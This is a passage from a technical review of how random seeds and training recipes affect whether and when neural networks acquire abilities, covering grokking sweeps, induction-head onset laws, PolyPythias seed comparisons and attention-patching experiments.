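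The original 0.5-billion-parameter model scores 39.5% on MMLU, against 25% for guessing. Resetting its last layer removes this ability, so copies of the model with that layer reset have to learn it again. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at about the level of guessing or above it. Above 20%, the copies consistently beat 25%.

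The failed copies scored near zero, far worse than guessing, because they did not answer with one of the four options. The second group had learned the format, and its better members could also use the model's knowledge of the subject. The gap between the clusters therefore reflects the ability to follow the format more than knowledge of history or chemistry.

Using a larger model had the same effect as adding relevant data. With the 10% mixture, only some copies of the smaller model beat guessing, but copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently, even at 5%. Results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed the same overall pattern.

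Copies of the larger model, however, did not form clear clusters at any mixture. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of MMLU data in the mixture from 0.01% to 0.5%, accuracy rose more continuously, and individual copies produced a valid option for some questions but not others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have kept a latent ability to handle multiple-choice questions, which a few examples could bring out. Because single copies could partly succeed, a change in the share of successful seeds cannot explain every improvement with scale.

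In the question-formation experiment, a model learns to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or moving the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" For "The dog that can swim will bark", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

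Across 80 seeds in each setting, runs settled on one of the two rules. On sentences where the rules disagree, a run scores 0% if it consistently follows the first-auxiliary rule and 100% if it consistently follows the main-clause rule. This is a clearer case of competition than addition, because a run that learns the first-auxiliary rule has still learned a complete rule that fits its training data. Whether a run counts as "failed" also depends on which rule the researchers wanted.

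The Qwen copies are a limited substitute for repeated pretraining. They share all their lower layers, which hold most of what the original model learned, so the experiment measures how much chance affects the recovery of an ability, not its first appearance. The spread could be smaller than in fresh pretraining runs because the copies start with the same useful features, or larger because an untrained layer on top of a trained network is an unusual starting point.

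Models pretrained from scratch show the same general trend. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, some of the smaller Pythia models never learned to complete a repeated sequence, while all ten seeds learned to at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success probability as low as 74%, so this is weaker evidence of reliable success than it may seem.

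### Testing whether the clusters come from the metric

One objection, based on Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about all-or-nothing scoring, is that a modest difference between seeds could look like the difference between failure and success. On 40-token answers, a run that gets each token right with probability 0.95 gets about 13% of answers entirely right, and one with probability 0.999 gets about 96%.

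Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured performance on a continuous scale. For each test sequence, they took the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token and the highest loss on any token, then averaged each measure over the test sequences. They avoided averaging over all tokens because errors are rare. If a model gives 39 correct tokens a probability of 0.999 and the last one 0.01, the average is still 0.97, although the answer will almost certainly be wrong.

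The two clusters remained on both scales. They were especially distinct in the addition task, and the sizes with the strongest split in accuracy also had the strongest split in loss. In the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out. Even in the most divided setting, with two layers, only 25% of runs failed, and these formed a wide bump on a long tail.

Two peaks in the probability across seeds do not by themselves show that skill falls into two clusters. Suppose a run's skill x follows a single bell curve across seeds, centred on zero, and the model gives the right token a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the variance of x is greater than 2, the probabilities cluster near 0 and near 1, even with no threshold in the scoring. Two peaks in the loss are harder to explain this way, because the loss keeps rising as the probability approaches zero and so spreads out the worst runs instead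 of squeezing them together. A wide enough spread of skill could still produce two peaks, but the combination of results makes this explanation much less plausible, at least for addition.

Clusters in a histogram can also arise by chance, so Zhao and colleagues checked for this with the dip test. The test takes the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of runs at or below each score, and finds the closest cumulative distribution with only one peak. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The test then compares this dip with those in random samples of the same size from a flat distribution. A dip larger than nearly all of those is evidence for more than one peak.

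For two tight clusters of equal size, the dip is 0.25, the largest possible value. It falls to 0.05 when one cluster holds 10% of the runs and to 0.01 when it holds 2%. By chance, 200 runs drawn from a flat distribution would usually produce a dip larger than 0.01. The dip test can support a claim of two clusters, but a negative result is poor evidence that no seed succeeds. The test is least sensitive just above the minimum capacity, where successes are rare.

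Across the same seeds, the distribution of training loss had a single peak. All the runs had learned the training task about equally well, and they split into successes and failures only on the longer sequences. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a steep metric exaggerates ordinary differences in quality, because the successful and failed runs show no such gap on their training data. Someone who watched only the training loss would also have no obvious sign that a run had failed to learn the general procedure.

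Some splits between seeds do show up in the loss. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight language models that differ only in their starting weights and data order. Each was trained for 272,687 steps, in one pass through a collection of web text. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better, and the three failed runs were worse at predicting ordinary text. A forecaster could use the loss to discard such runs, but that would not remove the failures that Zhao and colleagues found.

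### Splits seen with only a few seeds

Bimodal outcomes also occur outside next-token prediction on a fixed dataset. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), a model learns by trial and error to solve equations through a sequence of algebraic steps. Runs on the largest set of equations either progressed across several types of equation or stalled. In each stalled run, at least 85% of the solved equations were of the type that was easiest in training. On new problems, the stalled runs repeated short cycles of steps.

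The study found no evidence for three ordinary technical causes of the stall. The stalled networks had no more inactive units than the successful ones, an uneven mix of training equations did not explain the difference, and the networks' internal representations had not collapsed. With a modified training method, six of eight runs escaped the stall. Their test scores averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. The paper reports one average for all runs and another for escaped runs, because the average for all runs depends heavily on how many happened to stall.

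Eight runs are too few to estimate the success probability precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 97% for six successes out of eight, and 24% to 91% for the five out of eight in *Through the Looking Glass*. These results don't show which of the two recipes is more reliable.

*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate a larger one, using about 700 examples, and finds that some seeds collapse. It uses three to six seeds per setting, which the paper says is enough to establish that collapse occurs but not how often. Seeing no collapses in a setting is also weak evidence that they are rare, because if 30% of seeds collapse, three seeds will all succeed about a third of the time.

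### A success probability without a date

Zhao and colleagues measured each run at its end, so their results give the probability that a run learns an ability within the chosen training length, but not when it learns it. Two training recipes could each succeed in 60% of runs, with the successes all arriving between steps 5,000 and 6,000 in one and spread evenly over 30,000 steps in the other. Their final histograms would look the same. If F(t) is the share of successful runs that have acquired the ability by step t, the chance that a new run has acquired it by then is p · F(t), where p is the probability of success within the chosen training length and is the only part of the formula that the experiments estimate.

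It is also unclear whether the failed runs were stuck or just slow. Zhao and colleagues trained their models until they converged on the training data, but grokking can come long after that point. In the switch puzzle, Edelman and colleagues found that the smallest datasets from which a network could still learn also required the most steps, so a run with barely enough data may end before the network learns. Extending the failed runs would not settle the question cleanly for the counting task, because its learning rate falls so low by the end of training that the weights barely change. A fair test would retrain the same seeds on a longer schedule and count how many of the failed runs then succeed.

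## How much the recipe and how much the seed sets the onset time

Zhao and colleagues kept each recipe fixed, varied the seed and recorded only the final result. Researchers who study onset time usually vary the recipe instead, training one run for each, and fit a formula to the times at which the ability appears. The formula shows how much a change of recipe shifts the onset. To measure the effect of chance, they also have to retrain some of the recipes with new seeds.

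### A sweep of 384 grokking recipes

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Anish Kataria trained small networks on two tasks, addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The sweep combined three network widths, four training set sizes, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, giving 384 recipes across the two tasks. Kataria ran each recipe with one seed for at most 150,000 steps and defined the onset as the first step at which accuracy on unseen problems passed 95%. Training broke down in 28 runs, mostly because of a high learning rate with little weight decay. Of the other 356 runs, 297 grokked and 59 did not.

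The power law that best fits the 297 onset times is

T ∝ H^−0.27 · D^−2.04 · η^−0.50 · λ^−0.64

where H is the width, D the share of all possible problems in the training set, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. All four exponents are negative, so raising any of these settings brings the onset forward. The exponents imply the following speed-ups:

| Setting | Range in the sweep | Speed-up from doubling it | Speed-up over the whole range |
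|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 to 512 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Training share | 30% to 97% | 4.1 times | 11 times |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | 1.4 times | 5.5 times |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | 1.6 times | 8.8 times |

Multiplied together, the last column gives a factor of about 770 between the slowest and the fastest corner of the sweep.

The law explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the onset time (R² = 0.73). Adding terms for the task and for interactions, such as the weaker effect of weight decay when the training set is large, raises this to 82%. Kataria also tested the law by fitting it without any of the runs at one level of a setting, then predicting those runs. Depending on the setting, the median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the 90th-percentile error was a factor of 2.5 to 3.4.

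Theories of grokking predict steeper effects. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) and *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derive a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), so ten times the weight decay should shorten the delay tenfold. Kataria's exponent gives a factor of 4.4. Part of the difference may arise because Kataria counts from the first step of training, while the theories describe only the delay after memorisation. If memorising takes 500 steps and the delay falls from 3,000 steps to 300, the total falls from 3,500 to 800, also a factor of about 4.4.

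The fit leaves out the 59 runs that never grokked, so it probably underestimates onset times for the slowest recipes. A survival model that includes those runs gives the same direction for each effect. Nearly every recipe grokked at a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria concludes that weaker weight decay suppresses grokking however long training lasts, but no run lasted longer than 150,000 steps. One of the recipes Kataria retrained had a weight decay of 0.1, and it grokked with all five seeds. The evidence better supports a probability of grokking that falls as weight decay weakens than a strict boundary.

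### The seed's share of the variance

Kataria trained ten of the recipes with five seeds each, and the median coefficient of variation was 8%. One slow recipe grokked at step 13,120 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,224 steps. Another averaged 11,060 steps with a standard deviation of 1,503.

Kataria gives 18% as the largest spread, for a recipe near the edge of the grokking region. That recipe is not in the paper's table of the ten recipes. The table does include a fast recipe with a spread of 68%, and one of that recipe's five seeds failed, so treating 18% as an upper limit would be unwise.

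Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. If onset times follow a bell curve, a measured spread of 8% is compatible with a true value from about 5% to 23%. For the fastest recipes, the spacing of the evaluations also affects the measured spread. One recipe has a mean of 420 steps and a standard deviation of 45, which is what four onsets at step 400 and one at step 500 would give. Each training step used the whole training set, so the seed could not change the order of the data, whereas in language model training it does.

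According to Kataria, the seed accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variance in log onset time across the sweep. Among runs that share a recipe, it accounts for all of the variance. The variance across a sweep is the variance between the average onsets of different recipes plus the variance between seeds within a recipe. Suppose the natural logarithm of the onset time has a standard deviation of 1.2 between recipes and 0.15 between seeds. Squaring these gives variances of 1.44 and 0.0225, so the seed contributes about 1.5% of the total. If every run uses the same recipe, only the 0.0225 remains, but 95% of the runs are still spread between 25% earlier and 34% later than the typical one.

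The seed's share of the variance therefore depends on which recipes the researcher chose to compare. If the standard deviation between recipes were 0.3 instead of 1.2, the same seeds would account for 20% of the variance. A small share can result from a very wide sweep or from very consistent training. A forecaster needs the spread between seeds, in steps or as a percentage of the onset time, for recipes close to the one in question.

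Seeds also explain little of the law's error. The basic law leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, and the extra terms explain nine points of that. The remaining 18 points may arise mostly because the true relation between recipe and onset is not quite a power law. This is likelier than Kataria's explanation, which attributes most of them to settings outside the sweep, because a setting that stays the same in every run cannot make the runs differ.

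### Model sizes at which every seed groks

Width had the weakest effect in Kataria's sweep. Song and Ye found a much stronger effect of model size in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They trained two-layer transformers on division with between 97 and 139 numbers. In their fitted law, the time to generalise falls as P^−1.11, where P is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger generalises about 13 times sooner. Kataria's widest networks had nearly ten times as many parameters as the narrowest but grokked only 1.5 times sooner, so an exponent measured on one architecture can't be relied on for another.

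Their main question was at what size grokking begins. The smaller models that could learn the task generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, and a delay appeared only in larger ones. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same models on random answers containing as much information as the real training set. The number of passes through the data that this took was about

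12 · exp(11.1 · f)

where f is the share of the model's storage capacity that the dataset fills. If the dataset fills 20% of a model's capacity, memorising takes about 111 passes. In a model twice as large it fills 10%, and memorising takes about 37. Doubling the size thus makes memorisation three times faster here but generalisation only 2.2 times faster. Above some size, memorisation comes first and the model groks.

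The predicted crossing point ranked the ten datasets almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than predicted. The gap changed with the recipe. At a weight decay of 0.01, the median gap was about 78% across the three cases that Song and Ye could measure. A law can rank recipes correctly and still mispredict every onset, so a high rank correlation is little evidence that the errors are small.

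Song and Ye counted a model size as grokking only if all ten seeds showed a delay, even of one pass, so whether a size counts depends on the number of seeds. If 90% of seeds at some size show a delay, ten seeds will all show one 35% of the time, and five seeds 59% of the time. Adding seeds can therefore only raise the size at which grokking seems to begin. When they kept the same five seeds throughout, the classification changed for 76 of 1,736 combinations of model size and dataset.

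The criterion also excludes many runs that did grok. In 633 of the combinations, at least one seed showed no delay, so the size did not count. The totals imply that about 38% of the runs in those combinations still had a delay. With 149 numbers and a width of 96, for example, six seeds showed a delay and four did not. The criterion is suited to finding sizes at which grokking happens reliably. For a forecast, the share of seeds with a delay is more useful, because it distinguishes a size where nine runs in ten have a delay from one where none do.

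The fitted laws also predicted that no model size would grok consistently above about 168 numbers (95% interval 149 to 193). Song and Ye then found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191 numbers, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The laws predicted the trend correctly but the boundary only approximately.

### A law for induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues developed a similar law for language models. They trained 32 models of 50 to 350 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of web text, and varied the batch size and the context size (the length of each training sequence). They fitted the law to 29 of these models and to six Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

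To score a head, they give the model a random string of tokens followed by a copy of itself, and measure how much each token in the copy attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. The onset is the first bend in the highest-scoring head's curve.

The law for the number of updates (training steps) U and the number of tokens N at onset is

U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

N = U · B · C = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

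where B is the batch size in sequences, C is the context size in tokens and T = e^13.26, or about 574,000. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size cuts the steps by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. A larger batch therefore makes induction heads appear earlier on a chart of steps and later on a chart of tokens. Lengthening the context brings the onset forward in steps here, although the theory of Muşat and colleagues predicts a slower start, because here it also gives the model more text per step and more repeated patterns to learn from.

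The law predicts the onset time only for models that form induction heads. None formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues left those three models out of the fit. In a separate experiment with 60 models, they controlled how often tokens recurred in the training text and how often a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed only when both rates were high enough. When the same token followed in only 10% of cases, none formed, however often tokens recurred. They trained one model per combination of rates, so the experiment shows where the boundary lies but not how often the outcome near it depends on chance.

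The predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986, which makes the law look more precise than it is. Converting steps into tokens multiplies both the prediction and the observation by the same B · C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million tokens per step, so the two counts would rise together even if the law predicted the steps badly. A fairer test is to predict the number of steps for models left out of the fit. In five such tests, each with seven models left out, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

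Aoyama and colleagues also trained six of the recipes with two more seeds each. Their table gives averages such as 4.308 without a unit, and the values fit the rest of the results if they are base-10 logarithms of the number of steps. Converted back, they can be set beside the law:

| Batch size, context size | Average onset over three seeds (steps) | Spread between seeds | Onset from the law (steps) | Observed divided by law |
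|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 64 | 20,300 | 14% | 15,600 | 1.30 |
| 16, 256 | 6,730 | 15% | 6,610 | 1.02 |
| 16, 1,024 | 3,210 | 7% | 2,800 | 1.15 |
| 16, 2,048 | 2,870 | 2% | 1,820 | 1.58 |
| 128, 1,024 | 970 | 5% | 1,300 | 0.75 |
| 512, 1,024 | 810 | 8% | 780 | 1.05 |

The spread between seeds is about 7% in the middle of the range, close to Kataria's 8% on a very different task. Three seeds are too few to trust any single row, and the 2% could easily be luck. The law's error exceeds the spread between seeds in four of the six rows, even though the fit included one run of each recipe.

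### The effect of model size

Model size made no detectable difference to when induction heads formed. When the law included model size, the exponent on it was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. Within that interval, a tenfold larger model could still form induction heads up to 26% earlier or 33% later.

Evidence from a related component suggests that model size may affect onset time. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Induction heads depend on these heads to know which token came before which. The curves were very similar across seeds of the same size, but in larger models the heads appeared earlier, strengthened faster and ended up stronger.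 The two results can both hold, since Trott measured only one part of the induction circuit and included smaller models. Still, a forecaster should allow for a modest effect of size.

### The law applied to Pythia

All the Pythia models used batches of 1,024 sequences and contexts of 2,048 tokens. The law gives

N = 574,000 · 1,024^0.63 · 2,048^0.38 ≈ 574,000 · 78.8 · 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens

Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the predicted onset is at roughly step 390.

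The public Pythia checkpoints suggest that induction heads appear later than predicted. One checkpoint is at step 512, after 1.1 billion tokens, and the next is at step 1,000, after 2.1 billion. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 in all seven Pythia models it covers. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, cites Tigges and colleagues, who followed induction through all the Pythia checkpoints and dated it to about 2 billion tokens. If the heads formed between steps 512 and 1,000, they appeared 1.3 to 2.6 times as late as predicted.

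Much of the gap could come from how onset is defined. Aoyama and colleagues date it to the start of the rise, while someone comparing checkpoints usually looks for a score that is already high. Suppose a score starts to rise at step 400, then reaches 0.3 at step 512 and 0.9 at step 1,000. The start of the rise is close to the law's prediction, but a threshold of 0.5 puts the onset at step 1,000, the first checkpoint to pass it.

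Changing what the score measures matters less. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a second law to how accurately models complete the repeated string, again using the first bend. For Pythia, this law gives about step 450, while the law for attention gives 410 with unrounded coefficients, a difference of about 10%.

The shape of the law may explain some of the rest. Aoyama and colleagues note that the onset changes little once the batch size exceeds 128. Between batch sizes of 128 and 512 in the table, the onset fell by 16%, while the law predicts 40%. Pythia's batch size is 1,024, twice as large again. Extending the table's weaker trends from the measured 810 steps, by one doubling of batch size and one of context size, gives about 660 steps, or 1.4 billion tokens. This is within the observed interval, with no change of criterion. The estimate is rough because it is based on a few small models,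 and there is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000 to test it against.

Pythia is not an independent test of the law either, because the fit included six Pythia models. Those six share a batch size and a context size, so they cover only one combination of the two. The law also has no term for the learning rate, which did not vary among the other 29 models.

Even published onset times for the same models can differ. For the models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while Aoyama and colleagues cite 1 to 3 billion. A forecaster who takes an onset time from the literature needs to know how it was read off the training curve.

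### A centre without a spread

Before training starts, a forecaster can use a recipe law to make a central estimate of the onset time and to see which recipe changes would move it most. The law doesn't predict how widely runs of the same recipe vary around their average, and R² and correlation don't measure that spread either, because they describe the fit across recipes.

The law's own error is a separate source of uncertainty, and in Kataria's sweep it is the larger one. If errors in log onset time follow a bell curve, a median error of a factor of 1.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6. The spread between seeds is nearer 0.1. For a central estimate of 10,000 steps, these figures give the following ranges:

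| Basis of the forecast | 90% range for the next run (steps) |
|---|---|
| The recipe law alone | 3,700 to 27,000 |
| One earlier run of the same recipe | 7,900 to 12,600 |
| The exact average over many runs of the same recipe | 8,500 to 11,800 |

Variation between seeds contributes only about 3% of the variance in the forecast error in the first row, and all of it in the last. A single earlier run of the same recipe removes most of the uncertainty. Further runs narrow the range only a little, but they are the only way to measure how much the onset time varies between seeds.

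All three ranges apply only if the next run acquires the ability. If a recipe succeeds in 60% of seeds, the forecast must also include a 40% probability of no onset before training ends. A law fitted only to successful runs omits that probability.

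## Language models trained again with a different seed

Aoyama's experiment used three seeds per recipe, which is too few to show how widely onset times vary in a language model. PolyPythias has ten seeds at each of its five model sizes. The PolyPythias paper concluded that training is largely stable across seeds, but a later study of the same models concluded that abilities appear at random points during training. The two studies disagree mostly because they measured different things.

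### Learning phases in PolyPythias

van der Wal and colleagues tested the 50 runs on eight standard benchmarks. On four of them, no size of model beat guessing. On the other four, which include easy science questions, runs of the same size mostly followed similar curves. Answers stopped looking random at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The researchers also trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activations. The scores of these classifiers began to rise at about the same step and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with very similar curves at every size.

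Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers. van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the original run of the same size, using a measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of questions on which the two runs give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If the models choose each of four options equally often, c is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs disagree on 37.5% of the questions. The researchers suspect that all the models start with the same wrong default answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

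They also looked for phases in the weights. They calculated statistics such as the overall size of the weights at each checkpoint, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns every checkpoint to one of a few states. Nearly all runs passed through five states in the same order. The table gives the average step of each change of state and its spread across seeds:

| Model size | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
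|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, without two outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

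At the four smaller sizes, the spread is at most 14% of the average and usually below 10%, much like the spread between seeds in Kataria's and Aoyama's experiments. At 410 million parameters, the spread of the first change is larger than the average, so at least one run must have changed state far later than the others. But the states describe only the weights, and van der Wal and colleagues leave open whether any state corresponds to an ability.

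The two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, had spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Their weights left the normal sequence of states long before their accuracy fell, but this was not a useful early warning. Predictions of final accuracy from part of a run were unreliable until about step 120,000 of 143,000.

Two outliers in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A run counts as an outlier if its final accuracy is more than two standard deviations from the average, and this rule can miss failures. If three runs in ten failed equally badly, they would lower the average and widen the spread so much that each would be only 1.5 standard deviations below the average.

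### The same models on single prompts

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied when each of these runs first gives the right next token for each of four prompts. The first prompt contains a string followed by a copy with the last token missing. The second tests whether the model completes "atten" with "tion" after seeing the two together earlier. The third requires the model to continue a numbered list. The fourth tests indirect object identification, which means working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

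They first test the final checkpoint. If the correct token is not the model's top choice there, the run counts as never having learned the task. Otherwise they use binary search to look for the first checkpoint where it is the top choice. They test a checkpoint in the middle, keep the earlier half if the model succeeds and the later half if it fails, and repeat. This takes about eight tests instead of 154.

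Binary search is reliable only if a model never loses the ability after gaining it. Baherwani and colleagues report that this was true in practice. The check of the final checkpoint relies on the same assumption, because a run that learned the task and then lost it would look like one that never learned it. The risk is greatest for the small models, whose benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in PolyPythias.

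Some of the smaller runs never learned to copy. Among those that did, the step of first success varied widely. Larger models succeeded earlier on average across the tasks. Even small models learned the "attention" prompt early, but many seeds still failed at indirect object identification at around 124 million parameters.

The onset is sudden even when the measure is the probability of the correct token, not just whether it is the top choice. In the plotted runs, this probability stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues had found clusters of successes and failures among finished runs. These results show that successful runs can also differ in when they succeed.

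### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues copied part of the newer model's behaviour into the older one to find out what changed at the jump. An attention head calculates a pattern S, the weights it gives to each earlier token, and uses those weights to combine information V from the tokens. Its output is therefore S · V.

The researchers ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and saved each head's pattern, S′. They then ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, leaving its weights unchanged but replacing one head's pattern with the saved one, so that the head's output became S′ · V. After trying each head separately, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads for which the replacement had raised the probability of the correct token most.

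This recovered most of the jump in probability. On the copying prompt, the important heads included one that had learned to attend to the previous token and one that had learned to attend to the token to be copied, and the model needed both.

The older model could therefore use the information once its heads attended to the right tokens, which supports the claim that it had lacked only the right attention patterns. The experiment does not explain why a model learns these patterns much earlier with one seed than with another. The researchers also selected the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the test, which makes a positive result more likely.

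### Sparse patterns and long contexts

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues created two tasks in which they knew what the model should attend to. In the linear map task, the model reads a row of S random bits and produces a second row. Each new bit depends on whether s particular bits in the first row contain an odd or even number of ones. This resembles the light-bulb puzzle of Edelman and colleagues, except that the model has to solve one puzzle for each output bit.

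On a task with 16 bits, where three bits determine an output bit, a small transformer learned in jumps. In the jump the researchers examined, two attention heads together picked out the three bits that determine one output bit. Runs with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times, even though the data and architecture were the same.

Difficulty depended on the length of the row and the share of relevant bits. With eight bits, the model could learn any version of the task. With 16, it had the most trouble when about half the bits were relevant. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless only one bit or all 32 were relevant. The number of possible groups of relevant bits follows the same pattern. There are 560 groups of three and 12,870 groups of eight in 16 bits, while 32 bits contain about 601 million groups of 16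 but only one group of 32.

In the cellular automaton task, each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. This pattern is simple at every row length, but it is harder to find in longer rows. The initial plateau was longer for longer rows, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention scores towards the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length. Longer rows also meant fewer sequences per batch, because the number of tokens per batch was fixed, but the effect of the bias suggests that finding the right cells was the main obstacle.

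More attention heads helped on both tasks, as long as each head remained large enough. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the pattern. This could explain why larger models learn earlier, although extra layers had mixed effects. On the linear map task, models with 8 or 12 layers failed where a single layer succeeded. The main comparisons average the loss over three seeds, so they show what makes the typical wait longer but not how much the wait varies between seeds.

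### How averages hide variation and single prompts exaggerate it

The benchmark curves in PolyPythias can look almost identical even if each run learns individual questions at very different times. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and each run learns each one at an independent random step between 2,000 and 60,000. The standard deviation between runs would be about 16,700 steps for the time a single question is learned, but about 900 steps for the time half of the questions are learned, because early and late questions balance out. Halfway through, two runs would have about the same accuracy but would often get different questions right, as the PolyPythias runs do.

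The onset measured on a single prompt reflects quirks of that prompt as well as the ability itself. Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task had different onset times. They speculate that a model may learn all at once how to copy, but learn at different times which prompts call for copying.

Their comparison of attention heads gives this idea some support. For two copying prompts, the sets of 16 most important heads shared six on average, which by the researchers' measure was nearly five times the overlap expected by chance. The comparison includes only the seven of ten 410-million-parameter runs that solved every copying prompt tested, although all ten solved the main prompt. One of the seven was seed 4, an outlier in PolyPythias, so a run can score poorly on average and still have a particular ability.

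The measured spread between seeds can depend heavily on how many prompts the test uses. Suppose the onset of a task varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3,000 steps, and each prompt adds independent variation of 8,000 steps. The onset on a single prompt then has a standard deviation of √(3,000² + 8,000²), or about 8,500 steps, which is the right figure for a forecast about that prompt. The average onset over 100 prompts has a standard deviation of about 3,100 steps, which is the right figure for a forecast about the task as a whole.

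Gaps between checkpoints hide variation between runs early in training. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so a run that learns a task at step 600 and another that learns it at step 950 both get a recorded onset of 756, the midpoint. If the onset of induction heads in Pythia varied by about 7% between seeds, as it did in Aoyama's experiment, the difference would be a few dozen steps, too small to detect with these checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks at wider intervals, at steps 3,000, 13,000, 23,000 and so on, so improvements at steps 4,000 and 12,000 would both first show up at step 13,000.

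Baherwani and colleagues avoided most of this problem in a smaller experiment by testing 160-million-parameter models, trained with four seeds, every ten steps. But the runs lasted only 5,000 steps and used different training text, and none of the models learned the copying task. Frequent testing helps date early abilities, but it cannot date any that would appear after the run ends.

### Model size and onset

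The finding that larger models learn earlier seems to conflict with Aoyama's law, in which model size has no detectable effect on when induction heads form. Van der Wal and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that several circuits appear in Pythia between 2 billion and 10 billion tokens into training, whatever the model's size.

These studies date different events, which explains most of the conflict between them. Aoyama and colleagues date the first bend in a head's attention score. Baherwani and colleagues date the point when the model ranks the correct token above every other token, which requires the head to outweigh whatever else the model has learned. Trott found that previous-token heads strengthen faster in larger models and end up stronger.

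Suppose an attention head starts to form at step 400 in both a large and a small model, and must reach a strength of 0.5 to change the answer. If it gains 0.1 per 1,000 steps in the large model, the ability appears at step 5,400. If it gains 0.02 per 1,000 steps in the small model, the ability appears at step 25,400. Model size can therefore greatly affect when a model can use a component, even if it has little effect on when the component starts to form.

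The average onset times may also understate the effect of model size, because they exclude runs that never succeed, which are mostly runs of small models.

### How the predictions of different seeds diverge and reconverge

Onset times depend on a chosen task, but researchers can also compare the predictions of different seeds without choosing one. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this for five of the ten PolyPythias seeds. For each piece of text, they compared the probabilities p(x) and q(x) that two runs gave to every possible next token x, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

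Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x))

This is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they move apart. The average over 4,662 tokens of text changed in four phases:

| Training steps | Distance between seeds | Predictions at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Based on how common each token is |
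| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Beginning to use context |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly in larger models | Increasing use of longer contexts |

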